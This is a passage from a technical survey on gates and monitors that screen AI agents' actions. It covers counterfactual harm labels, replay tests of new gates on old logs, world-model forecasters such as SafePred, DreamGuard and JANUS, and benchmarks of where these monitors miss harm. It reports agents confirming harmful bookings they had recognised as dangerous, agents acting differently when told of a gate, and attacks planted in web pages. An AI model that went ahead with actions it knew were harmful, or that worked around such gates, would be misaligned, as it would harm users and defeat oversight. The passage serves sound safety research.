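G is the worst violation of the safety limit if the vehicle follows its own policy, and G′ is the worst violation if it switches to the default now. Both are negative when the vehicle stays clear of obstacles. The inner maximum allows the vehicle to pass closer to a wall than the default would, as long as it doesn't hit the wall.

The program restarts the simulation from each state the vehicle visits and runs the default for four or five steps with the same random disturbances. A learned estimate covers the steps after that. This added 5% to the training time for a small rover on a slippery track and 25% for a truck parking its trailer.

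The researchers tested the trained policies from 20,000 random starting points, including some where it was already too late to brake. They compared ten kinds of penalty, including these four.

| What the penalty covers | Rover: chance of harm | Rover: success | Truck: chance of harm | Truck: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations above the default's average over all starts | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
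| Violations above the default's average from the current state | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Severity of counterfactual harm | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Probability of counterfactual harm | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

Success means reaching the goal safely from a start where braking would have kept the vehicle safe. A harm penalty performed best in both settings, but the best version differed between them, and using the wrong one lost most of the advantage. Vaskov and colleagues explain that, for the truck, avoiding all harm sometimes requires exactly the maximum braking force, which a policy that picks its actions at random rarely hits. A penalty on the severity of harm at least rewards braking close to that force.

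The simulator runs both branches and measures their consequences, so this is one of the few tests against counterfactual harm itself. The numbers depend on a default that the researchers designed by hand. The trained vehicles sometimes stayed safe in situations where braking would have failed. A default with evasive steering would therefore set a higher standard, so some runs that now count as harmless would count as harmful.

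### Finding the step that went wrong

Replay can also label single steps of a run that has already failed. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in systems where several language-model agents work together, to find the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. A language model reads the failed run and the correct solution, and proposes a small correction to the first step. The agents then redo every later step. If they fail again, the program restores the first step and corrects the second, and so on until a run succeeds. The program also takes successful runs, corrupts a randomly chosen step, and keeps the new run if it fails. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

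Zhang and colleagues used these to train a fairly small model to find the faulty step from the record alone. Half of its reward depends on naming the right agent and half on the distance between the predicted step t and the labelled step t*:

exp(−(t − t*)² / 2)

This gives 1 for the right step, 0.61 for a neighbouring one and 0.14 for a step two places away. Without seeing the correct solution, the trained model found the exact step in 21% of cases in one part of a human-labelled benchmark of failures and 37% in the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from 2025, found it in 19% and 39%. On new failures labelled by the replay method, the trained model did better than Claude Sonnet 4 in all three areas, with 58% against 46% in mathematics. The model thus learned something from the replay labels, but less of it carried over to the human-labelled failures.

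The labels may be part of the problem, since the published procedure reruns each correction only once. Suppose a rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, even when the correction is irrelevant. If the real error is at the eleventh step, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten reruns succeeds and the program labels the wrong step as the error. Running each correction several times would help, but it would take several times as much computation.

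The labels are also based on task failure, but an agent can complete its task while doing a lot of damage. They compare the agent's action with a correction from a model that has seen the solution, and that correction may be far better than anything the agent would have done if a gate had held its action. To label harm for a gate, developers could keep the replay but replace the correction with the default action, and score damage instead of success.

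### Testing a new gate on an old log

The same comparison can be made for a whole gate. An organisation that wants a stricter gate usually has logs from the current one, and Zhao and colleagues examine how much of the new gate's harm can be determined from those logs. They replay each logged episode up to the first step where the new gate would have decided differently, and sort the episodes into three cases.

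- **Agree.** The new gate would have made the same decision at every step, so the logged outcome stands.
- **Stop.** The new gate would have ended the episode. The organisation has to declare what a stop is worth. In the study, a stopped task counts as failed, any harm done so far remains, and no more follows.
- **Continue.** The new gate would have refused a call and let the agent try something else. If the old gate never refused anything, the log contains no example of what the agent does after a refusal.

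The harm rate under the new gate is the sum of the three parts:

P(harm) = P(harm and agree) + P(harm and stop) + P(harm and continue)

The log and the declared value of a stop determine the first two terms. The third requires matching logged cases, reruns from snapshots, or bounds.

These comparisons rest on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the log. The model, the tools and the users must stay the same when the gate changes, and the agent must not act differently in anticipation of the new gate. The declared value of a stop must be correct, and a run from a restored snapshot must behave like a live one. An error in the value of a stop can change the result considerably. In one test with 1,000 logged episodes, replay put the harm rate of a stopping gate at 3.9%, counting as harmless the 372 episodes that the gate stopped before any harm. If half-finished work later caused harm in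 16% of those, the real rate would be about 10%.

The largest test used 7,200 episodes in which an agent carried out tasks on a Linux command line while a second model scored the risk of each proposed call. The logging gate let every call through. The two new gates would refuse calls above a set score and allow two retries. An episode counted as harmful if the agent had executed a command that broke a written policy, for example by using the network or changing files outside its own folders. A program checked for these violations, and the test did not measure any losses they caused.

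The stricter gate 2 would not have intervened in 4,271 episodes, 387 of which were harmful. In another 92, it would first have refused a call at the last step, and 23 of those already contained harm. In the remaining 2,837, the agent would have had steps left after the refusal. The harm rate would be (387 + 23 + 2,837)/7,200 = 0.451 if all of these had turned out harmful, and 0.100 if the agent had given up after each refusal. Zhao and colleagues ran the continuations from snapshots and found harm in 730, which gives (387 + 23 + 730)/7,200 = 0.158. They fixed this prediction before they looked at 7,200 live episodes with the same gate.

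| Harm rate according to | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| The log with refused calls simply left out | 0.311 | 0.190 |
| The log and reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |

The researchers had decided in advance to approve a gate if they could be 95% sure that its harm rate was at most 0.25, and equally sure that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. The reruns led them to reject gate 1 and approve gate 2, and the live runs led to the same decisions. Treating every refusal as the end of the episode would have put gate 1's estimated harm rate just under 0.25 and led to its approval, although its harm rate in the live runs was 0.288.

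The reruns slightly underestimated live harm, by 0.001 to 0.008, in all four comparisons of this kind, which included a different agent and an airline booking system. For the two gates in the table, the gap is too consistent to be chance, so something in the restored runs probably differed from live ones. The gap was too small to change either decision, but it would matter for a gate close to the limit.

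### What the reruns cost

Rerunning the continuations took 31,706 calls to the agent's model, 15% of the 204,875 that the two live tests used. Producing the log that the reruns depend on took another 102,779 calls, and including those reduces the saving to a third. The live tests were also larger than they needed to be. About 2,200 live episodes per gate would have led to both decisions in nine out of ten cases, using twice as many calls as the reruns but half as many as the reruns and the log together. Reruns therefore save many calls for a company that already logs its agents, but they are a poor choice for a company without a log unless it wants to avoid exposing real users to an untested gate.

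Snapshots also take time and storage. The program saved one before every call with a raised risk score, 16,456 in all. Each took about three seconds to save, and together they took up 441 gigabytes. Zhao and colleagues prove that for gates with a simple threshold, it is enough to save a snapshot when the score is higher than any earlier score in the episode. That would have cut the storage to 173 gigabytes.

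### What the log has to contain

Even a long log may not record which call caused a harm, and a comparison needs that information. In an example from AGENT-RISK, an episode's four calls have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a new gate would stop the episode at the third. If the log records only that harm occurred at some point, it doesn't show whether the gate would have prevented it. The gate would have been too late for harm from the second call but would have prevented harm from the fourth.

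Zhao and colleagues used 300 logged episodes to bound the harm rate of a stopping gate. With the time of each harmful action, they could certify a rate of at most 6.4%. Without the times, they had to count 37 episodes as harmful instead of 12, and could certify only that the rate was at most 15.9%. More episodes of the same kind would not have closed the gap. In the airline system, they could recover the times afterwards by running the checker over the logged calls, because those calls completely determined the state of the database.

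A log can determine fewer outcomes when episodes are longer or the agent's model is new. When episodes could last up to 40 steps, the share in which a retrying gate never intervened fell from 77% after one step to 57% at the end, and the log alone could only narrow the harm rate to between 4% and 47%. When the researchers replaced the agent's model with a newer one, the new model repeated none of 99 logged episodes, so replay could not determine any of its outcomes.

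Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the agent about the gate. In 400 matched episodes, the gate stopped the agent 181 times when the prompt announced it and 153 times when nobody had mentioned it, although an agent that knows of a gate might be expected to avoid it. They note that the extra text may have changed the agent's behaviour for some other reason. Ten episodes were harmful with the announcement and ten without, which is too few to rule out a moderate change in harm. Whatever the cause, the log of unannounced runs underestimated the number of stops after an announcement. Most organisations would tell their users about a new gate, though perhaps not their agents.

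### What a sandbox cannot restore

Restoring the files on a server is the easy part, and even that can fail. In an earlier attempt by Zhao and colleagues, none of ten restorations from later steps passed their checks. Every restoration passed in the main test, but the checks covered only the file tree, and nothing outside the sandbox was running. If restored runs can differ from live ones, adding more runs does not correct the difference. For gate 2, the harm rate was 0.092 below the limit, and 39% of episodes needed a rerun. If the reruns could understate harm by about 23 percentage points (0.092/0.39), no number of them would justify approval.

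Simulating people's responses is harder than copying files. In the backup example, the harm after asking is 0.1 because the simulated user approves the deletion one time in four. Real users of Claude Code approved 93% of requests, as the first section described. If this user did too, harm would follow asking in 0.93 × 0.4 = 37% of runs, and the difference between deleting and asking would shrink from 0.3 to about 0.03. The result therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about how the user would respond. Emails and public posts raise the same problem, because their harm depends on what the recipients do next.

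Shared systems cause a similar problem, because another agent may change the environment before the action or respond to it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues had one agent start a task and a second finish it in the same workspace. The second agent broke the policy in 11.5% of these relays. When they tested it alone, the rate was 17.8% from a clean workspace and just under 12% from a snapshot of a workspace that a first agent had left behind. Both agents broke the policy in 8.5% of relays, more than four times as often as if their violations had been independent. Testing each agent alone from a clean workspace would therefore have overestimated the second agent's violation rate and underestimated how often both agents broke the policy.

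When other agents can respond, they may also hide an action's effect. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose to investigate accidents by replaying them many times with one agent's action removed and measuring how much less often the harm occurs. Removing one agent's deletion may make no difference if a second agent would then make it instead, so they add replays that hold the second agent to what it originally did, much as Beckers and colleagues hold facts fixed in their definition of harm. They also compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one, and a large gap means that the harm came from the combination. The replays take outside tools' responses from the recording, which is safe, but once the deletion is removed, the agent may send a tool a new request for which the recording has no response. Sardianos and colleagues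 have not tested the design on real accidents.

Slow harms may never appear in a run, however long it lasts. Testers can set a server's clock forward by a year and make the database fail on any date, but some harms happen outside the systems they control. If an agent copies customer records to an outsider, the damage comes when somebody uses them, perhaps years later. At the end of the run, the outsider has the records, and someone still has to judge how bad that is.

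## How well do models forecast the later consequences of an action?

A gate on a live system often has no copy of that system in which to test an action first, and there is rarely time for dozens of trial runs. The gate can instead use a world model, which predicts how an action will change the environment. Some world models describe the predicted future in words, while others keep a numerical summary of the agent's run and estimate the risk from it.

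### Forecasts in words

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) uses a language model to forecast the consequences of actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. In its main example, an agent upgrades an operating system's Python version to get one project running. The project then runs, but other programs that rely on the old version break, and the user may have to reinstall the system. A judge that evaluates only the current step would probably allow the upgrade, because it solves the immediate problem.

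For each proposed action, SafePred gives the language model the current screen as text, the action, the user's task, a list of safety policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's plan. The model first describes the next screen, then the later effects, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can undo or leads away from the user's goal. If the action deletes last year's backups, the model might describe the next screen as "the folder is gone and 40 gigabytes are free" and the later effect as "if the database fails, nobody can restore last year's records". The model then lists the policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.

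If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the forecast, revises its plan and proposes another action. Chen and colleagues chose a summary for the long-term forecast rather than a step-by-step simulation because errors build up when a model predicts each screen from the last predicted one.

The forecaster is an ordinary language model with no special training. The researchers also trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 forecasts written by larger models. It therefore learned what those models expected to happen, and the researchers did not use recorded outcomes to correct the forecasts. The training examples came from the same benchmark used to test it, so its good score there is weak evidence of how well it would forecast on new tasks.

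On that benchmark, OS-Harm, an agent running the older model GPT-4o complied with the policies in 87 of 100 tasks without a gate, 93 with HarmonyGuard, a gate that judges only the current step, and 99 with SafePred. It completed 22 tasks without a gate, 24 with HarmonyGuard and 35 with SafePred. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, compliance was 55% without a gate, 93% with HarmonyGuard and 98% with SafePred. A language model judged compliance in both tests, so these results are harm labels, not measured consequences.

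The evidence that SafePred foresees delayed harm is much weaker. The published percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks, such as an agent storing a password in plain text. The agent complied in 41 of these without a gate, 41 with HarmonyGuard and 44 with SafePred. When the researchers removed the long-term forecast, compliance fell to 41, so the evidence for foresight comes from three tasks. With a general safety prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 but completed only one task.

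Chen and colleagues' results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks (25%) with SafePred, one more than without a gate. They report 35% for the long-term tasks, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks.

### A running measure of risk

A language model has to reread the recent history at every step, which is slow. *DreamGuard*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), instead uses a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size summary after each step. The network takes about 25 milliseconds per call, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

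DreamGuard uses a language model to convert the user's instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. It then combines these with its summary of the run so far to predict what the summary would be after the action. It uses the predicted summary to calculate the probability that the action is itself hazardous and the probability that the run is heading towards a hazard.

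Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns from recorded runs to predict a numerical representation of the next observation, which requires no labels. In the second, it learns from labels that mark the first hazardous step of each unsafe run. If that step is T, the target for the second probability at an earlier step t is

exp(−(T − t − 1) / 1.5) for T − t = 1, 2 or 3

The target is 1 at the hazardous step and 0 at steps more than three before it. Suppose an agent checks the disk, lists the folders, measures the backups and then deletes them. If the deletion counts as the hazard, the targets for the first three steps are 0.26, 0.51 and 1, even though these steps only read information and add no harm. The second probability therefore measures how close a hazard is, while counterfactual harm would be zero until the agent proposes the deletion. The database's failure months later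 affects training only if the labellers had it in mind when they marked the deletion as hazardous.

The gate combines the probabilities into one score:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁p)(1 − w₂m)(1 − w₃r)

Here p is the probability that the action is hazardous, m is a moving average of the second probability, and r is its average over the last few steps. The weights w are chosen on separate calibration runs. The gate blocks the action if p reaches a strict threshold and holds it if S reaches a second threshold.

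To set the threshold for holding, the researchers take the highest S from each of a set of safe runs. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, they would use the 95th-lowest of these values, so five of the 99 runs would have triggered a hold. Using each run's highest S matters because a gate that wrongly stops 1% of steps would interrupt about a quarter of 30-step runs, if its errors were independent.

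Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on the SafetyDrift benchmark, then tested it on held-out SafetyDrift runs and three other benchmarks. The table compares it with SafePred and with TRACES, another gate that tracks risk over a run. The first number in each cell is the share of unsafe runs in which the gate never intervened, and the second is the share of safe runs in which it did.

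| Benchmark | DreamGuard | TRACES | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 4% / 4% | 4% / 33% | 63% / 44% |
| AgentDojo | 23% / 29% | 65% / 20% | 67% / 5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 26% / 14% | 84% / 22% | 63% / 1% |
| ASSE-Security | 23% / 10% | 27% / 36% | 85% / 31% |

DreamGuard does best where the test runs resemble its training data, but every percentage in that test is a multiple of 1/27, so the test may have included only 27 unsafe runs. SafePred's poor results seem to conflict with its 98–99% compliance in the earlier tests. One reason for the difference is that most agents in the earlier OS-Harm test complied even without a gate, while only unsafe runs can count as missed here. These benchmarks also consist mainly of tool calls, whereas Chen and colleagues designed SafePred for screens.

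On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96% of unsafe runs, and on average 3.6 steps early. Its training target is zero more than three steps before a hazard, so the network may have partly learned to recognise tasks that tend to end badly, which would look like foresight in this test. On ASSE-Security, it intervened early in only 35% of unsafe runs. Two annotators agreed on the exact first hazardous step in 80% of ASSE-Security cases, so the timing figures there are somewhat uncertain.

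Predicting the next state reduced false alarms. When the network scored its current summary instead of the predicted one, it caught almost the same share of unsafe ASSE-Security runs, but its false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 25%.

The researchers also connected the gates to a live agent with simulated tools. Without a gate, 9 of 48 unsafe cases ended safely, compared with 20 with SafePred, 32 with TS-Guard (a model trained to check individual steps) and 35 with DreamGuard. The agent succeeded in 90% of harmless cases with either TS-Guard or DreamGuard. DreamGuard thus led to a safe ending in three more cases than TS-Guard, which makes no forecast. A language model judged the results.

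### Rewarding forecasts that lead to the right verdict

A forecast can be accurate about details that are irrelevant to harm. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, therefore train one language model both to forecast the rest of a run and to judge from that forecast whether the run is safe. In one example, an agent has set up graphics software that needs a particular driver, and later plans to install a newer driver for another project. The update will stop the graphics software from working, but it looks routine if the forecast omits this.

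During training, the model writes several forecasts for the same partial run and makes several judgments from each. A judgment earns a reward for the correct label and a valid format. The reward for a forecast S is

(1 − λ) × similarity(S, s) + λ × u

where s is a summary of what happened next in the run, u is the average reward of the judgments made from S, and λ sets the balance. The researchers got the best overall results with λ = 0.5. Suppose one forecast has a similarity of 0.8 but leads to poor judgments, with u = 0.3, while another has a similarity of 0.6 and u = 0.9. Their rewards are 0.55 and 0.75, so training favours the second even though it is less faithful to what happened.

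The training data consists of 75,180 partial runs. Language models simulated both the agent and its tools, and GPT-5.5 wrote the labels and summaries. Like SafePred-8B, the model therefore learned from other models' predictions of what would happen.

| Share of runs that became unsafe | No gate | Best other gate | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 17% | 6% | 5% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29% | 10% | 7% |
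| AgentLAB | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| LPS-Bench | 84% | 32% | 8% |

These rates use each benchmark's definition of an unsafe run and do not measure losses. The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, which tests planning over long tasks. The agent completed 68% of harmless AgentDojo tasks both with and without the JANUS gate.

Leaving the forecast out of the method raised the unsafe share on LPS-Bench from 8% to 21%. Both parts of the reward also mattered. Agents completed only 35% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks when the reward used similarity alone, and 39% when it used usefulness alone. When the researchers replaced the model's forecast with a summary of the real continuation, the unsafe share on LPS-Bench fell only from 7.5% to 5.3%. More accurate forecasts could have prevented some of the remaining failures on this benchmark, but not most of them.

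### Why accuracy hides the decline

The tests so far mostly measure whether a gated agent behaves safely or whether a gate flags the right runs, not whether the forecast itself came true. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the AGENT-RISK researchers) checked forecasts against recorded runs. The runs came from HarnessAudit, a set of simulated digital workflows with rules about data and permissions, and from IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks.

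Seven models received the history of a run and the next proposed action, then predicted whether a particular step would break a safety rule. Horizon 1 is the proposed action itself, horizon 2 is the action after it, and so on, up to horizon 6 in the workflows and horizon 3 in the household tasks. Some forecasters judged the step directly, while others first predicted each step leading up to it.

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall at each horizon. Recall is the share of risky steps that the model flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are risky. They also measured how often the model named a rule that the step broke.

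Their curves show that several models had much lower recall beyond the first horizon, even where accuracy stayed fairly stable. The models also became worse at naming the broken rule. For Qwen3.5-27B in the workflows, recall was lower at every later horizon than at horizon 1, regardless of which rules the model received or which method it used. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had fairly steady recall when it judged the requested step directly, and some models recovered at later horizons in the household tasks.

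Accuracy can stay high because most steps are harmless. Here is an invented example with 1,000 steps at each horizon, 50 of them risky.

| | Horizon 1 | Horizon 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Risky steps among them | 40 | 10 |
| Precision | 67% | 50% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% |

The model misses 40 of the 50 risky steps at horizon 6, four times as many as at horizon 1. Its accuracy falls by only two points because it raises fewer false alarms. Zhao and colleagues also found that some models with lower accuracy were better at detecting risk.

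Distant steps are harder partly because the model has to predict both what the agent will do and whether that will be dangerous. If a model predicts each further action correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five actions after the proposed one right only 33% of the time. Predicting every step can therefore work less well than judging the distant step directly. At horizon 6, with full access to the rules, Qwen3.5-27B had higher accuracy but lower recall when it predicted step by step. This fits Chen and colleagues' reason for avoiding long simulations, though the better method varied between models.

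### What the later label leaves out

In this test, a forecast made at step t for horizon h is scored against the harm label of a single step, t + h − 1, in one recorded run. Suppose an agent inspects a report, drafts a summary, publishes it with customers' names and then confirms that it is online. From the first step, the correct answers are "safe" at horizons 1 and 2, "risky" at horizon 3 and "safe" at horizon 4. A forecaster that answers "risky" at horizon 4 because the names will be public by then is scored as raising a false alarm. Because each label covers only one step, low recall at horizon 6 does not show how often a model would miss harm occurring anywhere in the next six steps.

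The correct answer also doesn't depend on a comparison with a default action. If the agent would publish the names whether or not it first inspected the report, the inspection adds no harm, yet "risky" is still the correct answer at horizon 3. A gate that held the inspection because of that answer would delay a harmless action and might not prevent any harm. Unlike a single recorded run, branching from a snapshot, as in the previous section, can show whether the inspection adds harm.

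A forecast of a 30% chance of publication may be right even if the agent redacts the names in the recorded run. Zhao and colleagues leave out later steps that a run never reached, so the longer horizons include fewer short runs. Some of the change in recall may come from this different mix of runs.

### What happens when a gate uses the forecasts

The researchers also ran agents under three conditions: with no forecasts, with forecasts the agent could request but was free to ignore, and with a gate that checked eligible actions and blocked those with a high predicted risk. In the main tests, the same language model acted as both agent and forecaster.

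The table compares runs without forecasts to runs with the gate. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent breaks rules about tools, data or information flow. The completion score measures how much of the task the agent finished. The last column is the share of household runs that completed the task and passed every safety check.

| Model | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Safe household success |
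|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four models safer in the workflows, and completion fell little or not at all for Qwen and Gemini. In the household tasks, only Gemini achieved more safe successes. When Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen three times without forecasts, its safety scores were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. A difference of two points can therefore arise by chance, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points in the workflows is uncertain, but Qwen's gain of 8.3 is fairly convincing. Qwen's gains were smaller, at 2.7 and 3.7 points, when a different model made the forecasts.

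Optional forecasts did little to improve safety, lowering the workflow safety score for Qwen and GLM and raising it for Gemini and GPT-5.6-Terra. The agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of workflow runs and usually changed their next action, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In several cases, an agent that had already prepared an action took a zero-risk forecast as confirmation and went ahead. One submitted a compliance report after such a forecast, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

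The gate raised the average number of tokens per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 (6.3 times as many) in the workflows, and from about 45,000 to 141,000 (3.2 times as many) in the household tasks. Much of the increase came from repeatedly sending the history and rules to the forecaster, and from the agent revising its actions.

Blocking an action also helps only if the agent can find a safe alternative. In one household run, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and returned advice to switch the strip off first, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed the same pour again, the forecaster gave it a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let it through even though the strip was still live.

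### Safety gains with spoiled forecasts

A gate can make an agent safer even when the forecasts it receives are useless, for example by blocking almost everything. Zhao and colleagues tested how much the forecasts' content mattered, including for Qwen in the workflows, by altering the forecasts before the gate and the agent received them.

| What the gate and agent received | Safety | Completion |
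|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

A safer outcome alone does not show that a forecast is good. Reversing the forecast gave the highest safety score because the agent completed almost nothing. With Gemini, the reversed forecast produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

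The irrelevant explanation is a weaker test of the forecast than it seems, because it replaced the text and removed the score but kept the judgment of whether the action was risky. The three other alterations that removed or damaged the explanation also kept this judgment. The gate could therefore still block the right actions, and the agent lost only the reasons. For Gemini, the irrelevant explanation lowered both safety and completion, so at least one agent seems to have benefited from the reasons.

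The sandbox result replaced the forecast with the immediate effect observed when the proposed action ran in a separate copy of the environment. This made little difference to safety for Qwen and GLM, but it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion from 88.2 to 89.7. None of the three agents became completely safe, because the sandbox checked one action at a time and later actions could still break the rules.

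### Scoring a supervisor by what it changes

A more direct test is to let the supervisor replace an action and measure what follows. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, correct stock records and send emails. A program restores the run to just before step t and executes the supervisor's replacement action a′. The original agent then carries on alone. The program does this k times, and repeats the procedure k times with the agent's own action aₜ. The effect of the intervention is

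(1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where Yⱼ is 1 if the task succeeds in the j-th continuation and 0 if it fails. Canale and Soulis use k = 5 and call the second term a paired placebo. It removes successes that the agent would have achieved anyway on a second try.

In one failed run, an agent paid compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. When Grok 4.7 replaced the email, the agent succeeded in five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo (+80 percentage points). When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced a refund one step earlier, the agent never succeeded, although it succeeded in three of five placebo continuations (−60 points). Without the placebo comparison, the second intervention would have appeared to make no difference, when it reduced the success rate.

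The live test used 87 runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded. The supervisor did not know which runs had failed. It saw each irreversible action before the action took effect and could replace one action per run. The net score is the average effect minus five points for each intervention. Canale and Soulis also tested four of the five supervisors in hindsight. Each saw the whole failed run, knew that it had failed, and chose one action to change.

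| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs, afterwards | Effect on failing runs, live | False alarms | Net live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

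GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as good as the best of these models at repairing failures afterwards, but the weakest at preventing them during a live run. On the same runs, its effect was 14.5 points lower in the live test than in the repair test (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). It tended to intervene early and tell the agent to read another document or order, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. The other three models showed no clear gap between the two tests.

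All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they rarely missed that something was wrong. They had more trouble choosing an action that changed the outcome. The false alarms did almost no harm, mainly because the agents could still finish these tasks after an unnecessary email or refund, but with real customers a mistaken refund would cost money.

The failing runs all came from three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successes came from a stronger one, so a supervisor might have recognised the agent's style instead of predicting the failure. Canale and Soulis tested this by adding six successful runs from the weaker agents, and found no more false alarms on the weaker agents' successes than on the stronger agent's.

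The test also illustrates how labels can mislead. Canale and Soulis compared 13 models on the 62 failed runs and measured how often each model chose the step that was most common among the others' choices. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others most but ranked eighth when scored by the effect of its repairs. The ranking by repairs is uncertain, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

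The sample is small, and the office is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same results. The researchers also kept only failures that the agent seldom recovered from on its own. These choices make the measured effects cleaner than they would be with real customers and changing databases. The test measures task success, which a program checks down to the cent, and it counts a forgotten email as heavily as a large mistaken refund.

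### Harm that no single page reveals

Even a good forecaster needs the facts that make an action harmful, and these may be on different pages. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 tasks around this problem. In one, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The client record says that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The booking page says that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. If I is the instruction and o₁ to oₙ are the pages, each task satisfies

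harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

The researchers showed models and people single pages to check that no page revealed the harm by itself. A model could tell the harmful tasks from harmless versions when it had all the pages, but not when it had only the client record or only the booking page. Annotators flagged 2 of 144 pages from harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from harmless ones.

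Each task has a harmless version in which one fact is different, such as a tub at 32 °C. In another version, the user's instruction states the danger in one sentence. Server logs record whether the agent confirmed the dangerous booking, so the test needs no judge for that. Whether the booking would hurt anyone is still a label rather than an observed outcome, because Mei Lin is fictional.

The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models that Zhou and colleagues tested carried out 71% to 92% of the harmful tasks without step-by-step reasoning and 18% to 52% with it. When the user stated the danger, the share fell to between 1% and 22%. They completed at least 92% of the harmless versions, so they were able to do the work.

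Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol carried out at most 3.6% of the harmful tasks, but three of their five configurations completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless ones. Only GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort carried out few harmful tasks (3.6%) while completing a reasonably high share of the harmless ones (84%).

Missing information was seldom the reason agents confirmed harmful actions. Agents opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99% of runs where the task led them to it. When Zhou and colleagues asked the agents about the same pages, the agents flagged the danger. A reasoning version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash noted the conflict in its reasoning in more than 80% of the runs where it then confirmed the harmful action.

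A separate gate could help with this last kind of failure by blocking an action that the agent has recognised as dangerous but proposes anyway, though the gate still needs both facts. SafePred receives at most seven recent steps, and the shortest route through a SEAM task takes 10 to 12, so the client record may have dropped out of its input by the time the agent confirms the booking. DreamGuard compresses the whole run into a fixed-size summary, which may lose a detail such as the 38 °C limit. Zhou and colleagues tested agents without such gates, so their results do not show how often either design would stop the booking.

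## Do learned estimators catch more harm than written rules?

A pattern match takes well under a millisecond, so a language model in the gate is worth running only if it catches harm that patterns miss. Few papers compare the two directly. Three from 2026 test written rules and a prompted judge on the same actions and score both against harm labels. A fourth compares several gates by how much damage occurred with each one in place. All four come from researchers presenting their own gate or benchmark.

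### The same actions under rules and models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested gates on 549 shell commands. Of these, 220 were dangerous, mostly from collections of simulated attacks, and 329 were ordinary. The gates saw the command but not the user's request. The researchers' own rule set, CARE, rewrites each command in a standard form and then computes

score = w₁ × operation + w₂ × path + w₃ × pattern + w₄ × structure

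The four terms, whose weights add up to one, measure how risky the operation is, how sensitive the affected files are, how well the command matches 139 known attack patterns, and how suspicious its syntax is. Low-scoring commands run and high-scoring ones do not. In the full version, a prompted judge decides most of the cases in between. The rules are hand-written, but the researchers tuned the weights and thresholds on 1,313 other commands, so even this rule set contains fitted numbers.

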